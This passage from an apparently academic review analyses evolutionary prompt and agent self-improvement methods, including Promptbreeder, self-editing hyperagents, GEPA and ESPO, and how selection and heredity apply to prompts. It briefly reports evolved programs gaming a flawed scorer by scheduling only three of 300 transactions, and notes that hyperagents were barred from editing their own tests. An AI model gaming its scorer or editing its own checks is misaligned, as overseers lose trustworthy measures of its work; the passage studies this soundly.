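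One comparison comes closer to testing the evolving mutation-prompts. Fernando and colleagues replaced Promptbreeder's method of writing the first prompts with APE's, and its evolving mutation-prompts with APE's single instruction for varying prompts. The full system did better on 21 of 24 simple language tasks, often by a wide margin. On forming plurals, for example, it scored 100% against 23%. But the comparison can't show how much the evolving mutation-prompts contributed, because the starting prompts also differed and apparently only the full system had worked examples.

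### Which operators made improvements

For GSM8K, the researchers recorded how often each type of mutation produced offspring that scored higher than the parent.

| Operator | Offspring that beat their parent |
|---|---|
| Zero-order hyper-mutation (fresh mutation-prompt) | 42% |
| Best prompts from the lineage | 26% |
| First-order hyper-mutation (revised mutation-prompt) | 23% |
| Population list, ranked | 12.7% |
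| Direct mutation | 12% |
| Population list, random order | 10.7% |
| Lamarckian mutation | 6.3% |

Both hyper-mutation operators did better than direct mutation, and Fernando and colleagues take this as evidence that self-reference matters. However, the most successful operator discards whatever the old mutation-prompt had gained through evolution and starts again instead of revising it. The operator that matches M′ = LLM(H + M) succeeded about half as often. So the figures support changing the mutation-prompt, but give less support to the idea that mutation-prompts improve by building on earlier ones. The percentages also include some lucky wins, since each score came from only 100 random questions.

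The most successful individual mutation-prompts raise a similar doubt. The paper lists six from a GSM8K run, with the share of uses in which each improved a task-prompt. "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" ranks first, at 24.13%. It differs from H by one letter, so the model may have copied it. The third, at 16.2%, is a request to explain the instruction like a good teacher talking to a child, and it matches one of the 56 starting mutation-prompts almost word for word. The last two, "100 hints" and "A list of 100 hints", repeat the text the researchers wrote for zero-order mutation.

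Only two of the six look new. One is a request to put the instruction in separate, simple sentences (17.8%), and the other is a request to simplify it as if for a child (10%). In this run, evolution seems to have worked better for finding a good human-written mutation-prompt than for inventing a better one.

### The ablations

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what difference it makes. Fernando and colleagues removed four parts they call self-referential, one at a time, on the mathematics datasets and on hate speech:

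- hyper-mutation, replaced with direct mutation;
- Lamarckian mutation, also replaced with direct mutation;
- the varied starting task-prompts, replaced with the plain problem description;
- the varied starting mutation-prompts, replaced with the text of H in every unit.

Only the removal of hyper-mutation tests self-reference in the narrow sense. The last two changes concern how a run begins.

These runs were smaller, with 10 units and 200 evaluations. The researchers counted how often the reduced system scored higher than the full one at the same point in a run. Nearly every removal hurt performance, and removing the varied starting task-prompts hurt it most. The measure shows how consistently a part helped, but a tiny advantage counts the same as a large one.

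The one exception was GSM8K, where giving every unit the text of H as its mutation-prompt worked better than drawing from the list of 56. This fits the list of successful mutation-prompts, where the same sentence came first.

In a further test on hate speech, the researchers replaced the problem description with "Solve the Problem", which contains no information about the task. The full system still reached 81.6% accuracy, but the version without Lamarckian mutation reached only 64.6%. The drop makes sense because Lamarckian mutation uses correct worked solutions, which were then the main source of information about the task.

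With Lamarckian mutation but none of the other three parts, accuracy was 68.7%. Restoring hyper-mutation raised it to 70.4%, then restoring the varied mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. Restoring the varied starting task-prompts added the remaining eight points. Hyper-mutation, which rewrites the mutation-prompts during the run, therefore made the smallest gain of the three, at less than two points. A difference this small could easily be chance, since there is only one figure per condition and no measure of variation between runs. The order in which parts are restored can also affect the gains.

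### How selection reaches a mutation-prompt

Because the tournament scores only the model's answers, a mutation-prompt survives when the task-prompts in its unit win.

Suppose the task-prompts in unit A solve 80 of 100 questions, but its mutation-prompt nearly always makes them worse. Unit B solves 74, and its mutation-prompt often produces large improvements. If the two units meet, A wins and the program replaces all of B, including the better mutation-prompt, with a copy of A. Unless the copy undergoes hyper-mutation, A's poor mutation-prompt is now in two units, having spread by hitchhiking on good task-prompts.

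Indirect selection can still work over many generations. A lineage with a good mutation-prompt should produce more winning task-prompts, and the mutation-prompt will spread with them. This resembles what biologists call the evolution of evolvability, in which a lineage's capacity to produce useful variation evolves. But crossover weakens this indirect selection, because it can move a successful task-prompt to another unit without the mutation-prompt that produced it.

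Promptbreeder also gives indirect selection very little time to work. Two operators use a unit's existing mutation-prompt (first-order direct mutation and the ranked list), and two replace it. Since all four are equally likely, a new mutation-prompt gets, after its first use, an average of one more use along any line of copies before it is replaced. One or two uses are a poor test of an instruction that improves a task-prompt perhaps a quarter of the time.

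Revisions rarely build on each other either. Zero-order hyper-mutation discards a mutation-prompt as often as first-order hyper-mutation revises one, so, leaving selection aside, the average mutation-prompt has had only one revision since its last fresh start. Even in a 30-generation run, the rewriting instruction stays the same in most generations.

### What would show that rewriting improved

Rising scores don't show that the mutation-prompts got better, because selection improves task-prompts even when the mutation-prompts stay fixed. Success rates within a run are also an unreliable measure of mutation-prompt quality. Early task-prompts are often poor and easy to improve, so a mediocre mutation-prompt may succeed more often at the start of a run than an excellent one does later.

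A better test would be to apply mutation-prompts from the beginning and end of a run to the same set of task-prompts, many times each. Scoring the resulting task-prompts on new questions would show which group of mutation-prompts produced better ones. Repeating the test on another subject would help distinguish a generally better rewriting instruction from one that merely contains hints about arithmetic.

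Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, ran a test of this kind on a system that can change much more of itself.

### An editable improver

The DGM-Hyperagents system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), in which a coding agent edits its own code and keeps the useful versions. In the original DGM, a fixed procedure written by people examines the agent's failures and proposes the next change. The agent can still get better at self-improvement, because solving coding tasks and editing its own code require similar skills. The skills no longer overlap if the task is, say, judging research papers.

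A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent takes the place of Promptbreeder's mutation-prompt, but it can also change its tools, its memory and how often it calls the language model. The model's weights stay fixed.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a very simple hyperagent. Its task agent makes a single call to a language model. Its meta agent can run commands, edit files, and access earlier versions and their results. The meta agent's instruction is just "Modify any part of the codebase", followed by the location of the code.

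Every version that runs goes into an archive, and any of them can become a parent later. The chance of choosing version i is proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is its task score, α_mid is the average of the three best scores, and nᵢ is its number of working children. If α_mid is 0.6, a version with a score of 0.7 and no children has a weight of 0.73, and one with a score of 0.5 has 0.27. After three children, the better version's weight falls to 0.18, so the weaker one becomes the more likely parent.

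Selection of the meta agent is still indirect, because α measures only the task agent's performance. But an archive keeps a good meta agent available even when it is attached to a poor task agent, whereas Promptbreeder's tournament would probably overwrite it.

### Controls and scores

The main experiment combined two tasks. In one, the agent read machine-learning papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the other, it wrote reward functions, the scoring code used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the self-modification. Each system ran five times, with 100 iterations per run, and the table gives median scores on unseen test tasks.

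| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The fixed-meta-agent control is the most relevant to self-reference. It could produce and test new task agents, but the initial meta agent made every edit. The full system did significantly better on both tasks, so letting the meta agent change helped.

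The zeros exaggerate the difference on papers. The initial agent scored nothing because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 50%, and one evolved version that accepted 99% of papers scored 49%. Much of the rise to 71% therefore came from learning to answer in the right format. Still, when the initial meta agent made the edits, at least three of the five runs failed to fix the format in 100 iterations.

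The full system's advantage over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task. An editable improver that started from almost nothing seems to have roughly matched a human-designed one. The comparisons are by number of iterations rather than amount of computation, and evolved agents could make more model calls per iteration, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

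The new system had no advantage over the original DGM in coding, the DGM's domain. It improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, while the DGM had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

### Testing the improver on a new task

To measure the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues define a quantity called improvement@k. A fixed meta agent gets k attempts to produce better task agents from a given starting point, and its score is the gain of the best one over the starting agent:

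imp@k = max Evaluate(A′) − Evaluate(A)

Here A is the starting task agent and A′ is any of the agents produced. The researchers picked the agent that did best on one set of problems and measured its gain on another.

They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and used them for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They chose the hyperagent from each run by how much its descendants had improved on it, reducing each gain by 40% per generation. A gain of 0.10 counts as 0.06 in a child and 0.036 in a grandchild. Unlike Promptbreeder's tournament, this criterion selects directly for producing good descendants.

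The researchers then separated the two parts of each hyperagent. With k = 50, the median gains over five runs were:

| Transferred part | imp@50 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

This is much stronger evidence than anything in Promptbreeder that an improvement procedure itself improved. The evolved meta agents started with the same task agent as the initial meta agent, on a subject new to them, and the worst of them did far better than the best run without transfer. Meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM produced no gains on the new task.

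The starting score was again very low because the initial grader's answers were in the wrong format. A human-written grading program scored 0.67 on the same test, slightly higher than the transferred meta agents. The experiment shows that a bare meta agent can become competent, but not that it can keep improving after that.

The code changes suggest that the meta agents had learned to record past scores, check for lopsided answers and keep a memory file for later versions. In one note, a meta agent wrote that version 55 was accurate but too harsh, version 64 was more balanced but less accurate, and the next version should combine their strengths. After version 66 accepted 94% of papers, a later note attributed this to phrases such as "critical yet fair" in that version's prompt and proposed explicit reasons for rejection. Later rewrites could use these notes on past scores, as in OPRO, but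 here the agent had built the record itself.

### Limits on further improvement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a transferred hyperagent pulls further ahead with time, as it should if better improvers keep producing still better ones. They let the meta agent keep changing for 200 iterations of mathematics grading. Transferred hyperagents improved faster early on, but their final median was 0.64 against 0.61 for fresh ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting from the human-written grader worked somewhat better, and the system raised that grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

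The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* suggests that the approach could lead to self-accelerating AI. Zhang and colleagues hope so too, but say their results don't establish it. Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because much of what surrounded the agent stayed the same.

| Part of the system | Promptbreeder | DGM-Hyperagents |
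|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Evolve | Evolve |
| Instructions for rewriting | M evolves, H is fixed | Evolve |
| Code and tools for rewriting | Fixed, apart from temperature | Evolve |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Test and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed |

In a side experiment, the researchers let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the hyperagents soon developed versions of a well-known strategy that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to candidates that have been tried only a few times. The average score over the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the evolved rules and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

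Even there, Zhang and colleagues kept the test and its scoring fixed, partly for safety, since an agent that could edit its own test could raise its score without getting better at the task. Fernando and colleagues point out the same limit in Promptbreeder, which can invent new ways to produce prompts but not to judge them.

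## Selection: which prompts survive and what the score rewards

Each system described so far scores its candidates on a fixed test. The score comes from a limited sample of questions, so the selection rule affects how much luck influences which candidates survive.

### Rules for keeping prompts

The simplest rule keeps the k prompts with the highest average scores. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, write it as

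Pₜ₊₁ = Top-k(Pₜ ∪ {P_new} | D)

where Pₜ is the population at step t, P_new is a new prompt and D is the set of scoring examples. EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm keeps the top N prompts in this way, and OPRO's list keeps the top 20. If k is 1, every new prompt descends from the current best.

A tournament, such as Promptbreeder's, compares prompts only in pairs. A mediocre prompt can survive if it is paired with a worse one, so the population loses variety more slowly.

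Both rules depend on average scores. They tend to discard a prompt that solves a few difficult questions but fails on most others, even if no other prompt can solve the difficult ones. Pareto selection compares prompts question by question and keeps any prompt that is best on at least one. In this example, 1 means a correct answer:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
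|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A top-2 rule keeps A and B, whereas Pareto selection keeps A and C. C survives because it is the only prompt that solves question 4. B ties for best on two questions, but A "dominates" it, meaning that A does at least as well on every question and better on question 3. The usual version of Pareto selection removes dominated prompts.

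Under Pareto selection, a poor prompt can survive because of one lucky answer. To preserve variety, *LEVI* instead groups candidates with similar features or behaviour into cells and keeps the best one in each cell.

### How often the better prompt wins

Suppose two prompts have true accuracies of 82% and 80%, and a tournament scores each on its own batch of 100 questions. The better prompt leads by two correct answers on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is √(100 × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20)), or about 5.5 answers. The better prompt wins outright about 61% of the time and ties about 7% of the time, so if a coin toss settles ties, it survives about 64% of the time.

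Scoring both prompts on the same 100 questions helps, because an unusually hard batch then lowers both scores. Only questions that exactly one prompt gets right can affect the result. Suppose the better prompt alone solves 6% of questions and the worse one alone solves 4%. The average lead is still two answers, but its standard deviation falls to about 3.2, and the better prompt survives about 74% of the time. Raising that figure to 95% would take about 2,100 questions per prompt with separate batches, or about 670 with a shared one.

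The benefit is greater when the two prompts give similar answers. Wang and colleagues argue that parents, children and siblings in a population get identical results on much of the dataset because they share so much text or meaning. Running them all on those questions costs money without helping to rank them. The waste matters because selection often accounts for more than 90% of an optimiser's total cost. Writing a new prompt often takes fewer than three model calls, while scoring it can take hundreds.

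Noise also inflates the winner's score. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 75% and each is tested on a separate set of 30 questions, the highest score will be about 87% on average. A fair estimate of the winner's accuracy therefore requires new questions.

### How GEPA works

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines Pareto selection with a model that diagnoses what went wrong. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, can optimise systems with several prompts, each controlling one component. A question-answering system might use one prompt to summarise a document and another to write the next search query.

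GEPA divides the training examples into a feedback set and a Pareto set. It starts with one candidate, the system with simple prompts, and repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent from the candidates that survive Pareto selection. The chance of drawing a candidate is proportional to the number of examples on which it is best, so in the table above A would have a 75% chance and C 25%.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch from the feedback set and records the traces, which include the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
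3. A feedback function returns a score for each run, along with any text from the evaluation, such as an error message or a list of failed requirements.
4. GEPA picks one component, taking them in turn. A reflection model reads the component's prompt, traces, scores and feedback, works out which parts of the prompt caused the failures, and rewrites it.
5. GEPA runs the revised system on the same batch. If the average score rises, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole Pareto set.

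GEPA uses Pareto selection to choose which prompts have offspring, but when the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the Pareto set.

Step 5 compares the parent and child on the same batch, which reduces noise but favours the child. The reflection model has just read about the parent's mistakes on these examples, so a rewrite can pass by fixing only those mistakes. The scores on the Pareto set are the more demanding test.

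In one multi-step search system, the original prompt for the second query was a one-sentence instruction to write a query based on the question and a summary. The evolved version adds that the first search often covers only one of the relevant topics, and that the new query should look for missing documents instead of paraphrasing the question. It also uses the population of the Madeira archipelago as an example, which probably came from a training question.

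Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule separately, on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The original prompts averaged 48.84%. GEPA reached 61.28% with Pareto selection, 54.89% when it always rewrote the best candidate, and 53.95% when it kept the top four. The search that always rewrote the best candidate found one better prompt and then used the rest of its budget trying to refine it. The choice of parents mattered more here than in EvoPrompt, probably because GEPA's experiment compared a varied set of parents with a very narrow one.

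### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more probable. They measured the budget in rollouts, each of which is one run of the system plus its scoring. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B.

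| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
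| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, and its average score was about six points higher. GRPO did clearly better on AIME, although that test has only 30 problems. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over complete runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. It spent most of them on the Pareto set, which was used only to choose between candidates.

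GRPO also learned from scores alone, while GEPA's reflection model read traces and written feedback, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of that feedback than for the value of evolution. GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA and got slightly worse on IFBench, so better settings or more rollouts might have helped it. Other projects have used hundreds of thousands of rollouts. In the main comparison, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, but training all of the model's weights gave a similar result.

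GEPA also beat MIPROv2, an established optimiser that searches for combinations of instructions and worked examples. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA averaged 65.22%, MIPROv2 58.67% and the original prompts 53.03%. Prompts that GEPA had evolved for Qwen3 8B still scored 62.03% on GPT-4.1 Mini. They transferred much better than the prompts Zhou and colleagues tested between InstructGPT and GPT-3, possibly because GEPA's prompts explain the task instead of relying on one model's reaction to a phrase.

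Other researchers have found gains with GEPA too. In *SecureForge* (2026), it reduced security flaws in model-written code significantly more than MIPRO did. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a handwritten prompt raised it by two points, which was not statistically significant. The mathematics result comes from a single optimisation run, so another run might do better or worse.

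### What the score rewards

The winning prompt in that mathematics test told the model to output only the final answer in a box and to give exact values instead of decimals. The scorer required an exact match, so answers that would have narrowly failed now counted as correct. The score mostly rewarded this better formatting, though the change was useful and also reduced the average response time by 30%.

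Agrawal and colleagues showed how closely the results follow the score by reversing it. They had GEPA look for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems. The prompts could not contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt mixed the usual instructions with facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% because most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

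A flawed scorer can reward failure. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined systems that evolve computer programs. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. Selection spread this exploit because it raised the score, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

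Even with a sound scorer, a prompt can fit the development examples too closely. Wang and colleagues rewrote prompts for IFBench using only examples that recent versions had consistently failed. Test accuracy fell from 38.5% with the starting prompt to 30.3%. The test set uses different kinds of instruction from the development set, and the rewrites had apparently added advice for unusual cases that did not help there.

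*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gives a milder example from question answering. GEPA and OPRO both returned the five-word starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", unchanged. It scored 50.2% on the test in GEPA's evaluation and 49.7% in OPRO's. MIPROv2 returned a detailed 60-word prompt that scored 47.4%. The 0.5-point difference between the unchanged prompt's two scores must be noise, and MIPROv2's prompt scored only 2.3 to 2.8 points below them.

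### Why prompts grow

Evolved prompts also tend to get longer. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for judging the sentiment of tweets. GEPA's prompt listed separate warnings about sarcasm, negation, emoji, the word "but" and rhetorical questions, while ESPO's covered much of the same material in a few sentences.

They trace this growth to three features of GEPA. The reflection model receives only three to eight errors per round, so it often adds a rule for a symptom without identifying the broader pattern. GEPA relies on one kind of rewrite, so it is likely to respond to persistent errors by adding more rules. With about ten candidates and 30 validation examples, a long prompt can win by luck.

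ESPO, short for Error-Structured Prompt Optimization, treats finding a good prompt as a problem of statistical estimation. It first collects every training error, and a model groups them into three to seven patterns. The model then writes new prompts by fixing the causes of the errors, merging redundant rules, removing rules that apply too often, or adding facts about the subject. After two rounds of combining and refining the best candidates, ESPO chooses the final prompt by bootstrapping. It resamples the validation examples 20 times, with replacement, and picks the prompt that ranks first most often, or the shorter prompt if there is a tie.

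The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on seven benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also ran GEPA with a limit on prompt length.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 70.91% | 1,878 |
| GEPA with a length limit | 71.00% | 1,171 |
| ESPO | 74.67% | 1,004 |

The length limit removed 38% of the text without reducing average accuracy, so many of GEPA's rules were probably hitchhiking on more useful ones. The exception was HotpotQA, where accuracy fell from 44.0% to 39.8%, so some of the rules there did matter. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless found GEPA's prompts to be up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which often contain several worked examples.

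ESPO's advantage in accuracy is less certain than its advantage in prompt length. Every method started from a deliberately bad prompt, such as "Refuse to answer", so the experiment tested how well the methods recover from poor instructions more than how well they improve good ones. On Qwen3 32B, most of ESPO's average lead over GEPA came from GSM8K, where ESPO corrected a problem with the answer format and scored 91.4% to GEPA's 35.4%.

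The evidence for bootstrapping is weaker still. ESPO's theory predicts that more varied candidates need more reliable selection. On the tweet task, adding variety to GEPA lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 67.4%, and adding bootstrapping as well brought it only to 67.6%. With 500 test questions, these differences are well within the margin of error. Resampling the same 30 examples can't provide new information about unseen questions, and the theoretical guarantee assumes that the truly best prompt already wins more than half of the samples.

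ESPO still keeps a population, combines its members and removes the low scorers, so it is better described as a form of evolutionary search than as an alternative to evolution. The search is short and starts with a more thorough diagnosis.

### Evolution and simpler search at equal budgets

Wang and colleagues test more directly whether a population is worth keeping. Their method, APEX, keeps only one prompt at a time. It sorts the examples into those that recent versions of the prompt always solved, always failed, or sometimes solved. It bases its rewrites mainly on mistakes from the last group and scores new prompts mainly on that group too. A new prompt replaces the current one if it does better on the examples chosen for scoring.

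Each method had 5,000 scoring calls per task. Over three tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, average accuracy was 49.3% for the starting prompt, 54.5% for GEPA and 60.5% for APEX. With Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 41.2%, 45.1% and 48.0%. With examples chosen at random, APEX's single-prompt search scored 42.9% on IFBench with Gemini, close to GEPA's 41.2%, so GEPA's population of prompts gave no clear advantage there.

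However, the experiment put GEPA at a disadvantage by scoring each accepted prompt on the full development set. This set has 500 examples for IFBench, so 5,000 calls cover only ten full evaluations. Agrawal and colleagues had already suggested using a smaller set to save rollouts.

*LEVI* does this while keeping an evolving population. It first scores varied starting prompts on all the examples. It then selects a small subset of examples on which those prompts rank in nearly the same order as on the full set, favouring examples that separate good prompts from bad ones and avoiding duplicates. On HotpotQA, it did better than GEPA with about 2,750 rollouts instead of 6,870. On four prompt benchmarks, it matched or beat GEPA with less than half the rollouts. GEPA seems to need many of its rollouts because of how it scores prompts, which an evolutionary search can change.

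Most of these comparisons come from the developers of a new method, which usually wins. *PrefPO* (2026) reports that its own optimiser came first on four of nine tasks, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two. The ranking can also depend on the number of runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared systems that evolve programs. On a geometry problem, AdaEvolve led when each system had one run, but EvoX led when each had forty.

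Oved and colleagues, who also wrote that paper, made the most careful comparison with simpler search, though it too concerns programs. They analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. As a control, a model wrote each program from the task description, without seeing earlier attempts. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads or writes), because the model had to read the current program and part of the archive. An independent attempt used only about 4,000 to 6,000. Comparisons with equal numbers of proposals had therefore given evolution nearly six times as many tokens.

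With equal numbers of tokens and without the scoring exploits, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. The other three margins were between 23% and 28%, all on one geometry problem where repeated changes to a good program kept improving its results.

In its favour, evolutionary search was still improving when the comparison ended, while independent sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks. Oved and colleagues accept this and call their margins lower bounds. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also found that evolutionary search beat independent sampling at producing research ideas for training a small language model. But that experiment matched the number of samples rather than tokens, so evolution may again have used more computation.

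A stronger reply for prompts is that scoring a prompt costs far more than writing it, and costs about the same however the prompt was produced. In the program study, evolution was expensive mainly because each new proposal required so much reading. With prompts, independent sampling would therefore gain fewer extra attempts from an equal budget. GEPA's test of selection rules also supports keeping varied parents, since Pareto selection beat greedy search by more than six points with everything else unchanged. But both methods were evolutionary, so the test did not compare evolution with independent sampling. A direct test for prompts would have GEPA's reflection model write many independent revisions of the starting prompt from different batches of errors, with the same total budget as GEPA.

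## Heredity: whether offspring prompts behave like their parents

Having a model rewrite an optimiser's best prompt helps the next generation only if the rewritten versions also tend to do well. Lewontin's condition of heredity requires this kind of correlation between parents and offspring. For prompts, the correlation has to be in behaviour, and similar wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for similar behaviour.

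### Similar text and similar behaviour

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. Computer code is even more fragile. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny language models that each write the program that trains their successor. Over three generations, 43 of 60 copies of the program were exact, and the other 17 all contained fatal errors, such as a misspelled file name.

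Hintze then added comments to the program. The models copy these comments, but the computer never runs them. An error that turned "ever" into "evs." in a comment passed to all 20 children and to all 20 children of one of them, but it had no effect on what the program did.

Prompts in ordinary English can also differ a good deal and still have the same effect. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 paraphrased templates for each. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points under conventional automatic scoring, but half a point when another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning. In a sample that people marked by hand, the answers from the 12 templates were all right or all wrong on 73% of questions.

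Much of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from the scoring. It still affects an optimiser with a rigid scorer, because a paraphrase that leaves a model's knowledge intact but changes its answer format can lose the parent's high score. The strength of heredity can thus vary between traits of the same prompt.

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) measured how well the similarity of two prompts' text predicts the similarity of their scores. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the distances between prompts with the differences in their accuracy. They fitted a correlation of the form ρ(d) = e^(−d/a), where d is the distance and a is a constant for each task.

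| Task | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Carrying out tasks in apps | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial terms | 0.86 | 0.64 |

A rewrite that moves a prompt by 0.3 would preserve much of its advantage at labelling terms but little of its advantage at writing formulas. These figures do not estimate heredity, because most of the pairs were not parent and child, and the analysis included only prompts that had ranked near the top at some point in a search. The fitted correlation also leaves out measurement noise.

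### Measuring heredity with a slope

Biologists estimate heredity by plotting a trait in offspring against the same trait in their parents and fitting a line:

offspring = I + b × parent

A slope b of 1 means that offspring inherit the differences between parents in full, while a slope of 0 means that the parent's value doesn't help predict the offspring's. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) applies this method to evolved robots, comparing each offspring with the average of its parents. For a prompt with one parent, the comparison can use that parent's value.

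The intercept I reflects changes that affect all offspring equally. If a rewriting model makes every prompt's answers 20 words longer, I rises by 20 and the slope stays the same. Heredity can therefore be perfect even when mutation is strongly biased.

The breeder's equation uses heritability, h², to predict the effect of selection:

R = h²S

*An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) defines S as the average of the selected parents minus the average of their whole generation, and R as the average of the offspring minus the average of the parents' whole generation. In the simplest case, h² is the slope b.

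In this invented example, five prompts differ in how often they lead a model to check its arithmetic. A model rewrites each prompt many times, and the last column gives the average checking rate for the rewritten versions.

| Prompt | Parent's checking rate | Offspring's checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 31% |
| B | 30% | 37% |
| C | 40% | 40% |
| D | 50% | 45% |
| E | 60% | 47% |

Both columns average 40%, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.4. If the optimiser keeps D and E, the selected parents average 55%, so S is 15 points. The equation predicts a response of 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, which matches the 46% average of D and E's offspring.

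If the rewriting model also added five points to every offspring, the new average would be 51%, but only six of the 11 extra points would be due to selection. Breeders can remove this bias by keeping an unselected control population. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, which reports an experiment on the plant *Arabidopsis*, calculates R as the difference between the selected population and its control, then estimates heritability as h² = R/S.

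### What the breeder's equation assumes

The equation assumes a straight-line relationship between parents and offspring, which Houchmandzadeh traces to a normal distribution of the parents' inherited values. Prompt scores can easily violate this assumption because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and one rewrite that breaks the answer format can reduce it to zero.

The trait must also itself cause reproductive success, or the calculation must include every correlated trait that does. According to *The 'algebra of evolution'*, this is feasible when breeders choose animals or plants by the trait itself, but much more tenuous in nature. Selection by an optimiser that scores prompts is close to breeding, whereas selection by people who copy prompts for many different reasons is closer to selection in nature.

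Even when these assumptions hold, the equation strictly predicts only the first generation. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* explains that selection changes the variation available to later generations, so predicting them requires more information or a simplifying model.

For prompts, the long-term result also depends on why the slope is below 1. In the invented example, suppose that the parents' measured rates were noisy and that rewriting preserves their true behaviour. D and E would then have been partly lucky, with a true average of 46%, and their descendants would stay at 46% even without further selection.

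Suppose the measurements were exact, but rewriting moved every prompt's checking rate 60% of the way back to 40%. Without further selection, the average would fall from 46% to 42.4% in the next generation and to about 41% in the one after.

The two cases also differ if selection continues. With enough variation to keep S at 15 points, the average in the first case rises by six points every generation. In the second case it goes from 46% to 48.4% and then 49.4%, and levels off at 50%, where rewriting lowers the average as much as selection raises it. An experimenter could distinguish the two by comparing grandparents with grandchildren in unselected lineages, since the slope over two generations would still be 0.4 in the first case but only 0.16 in the second.

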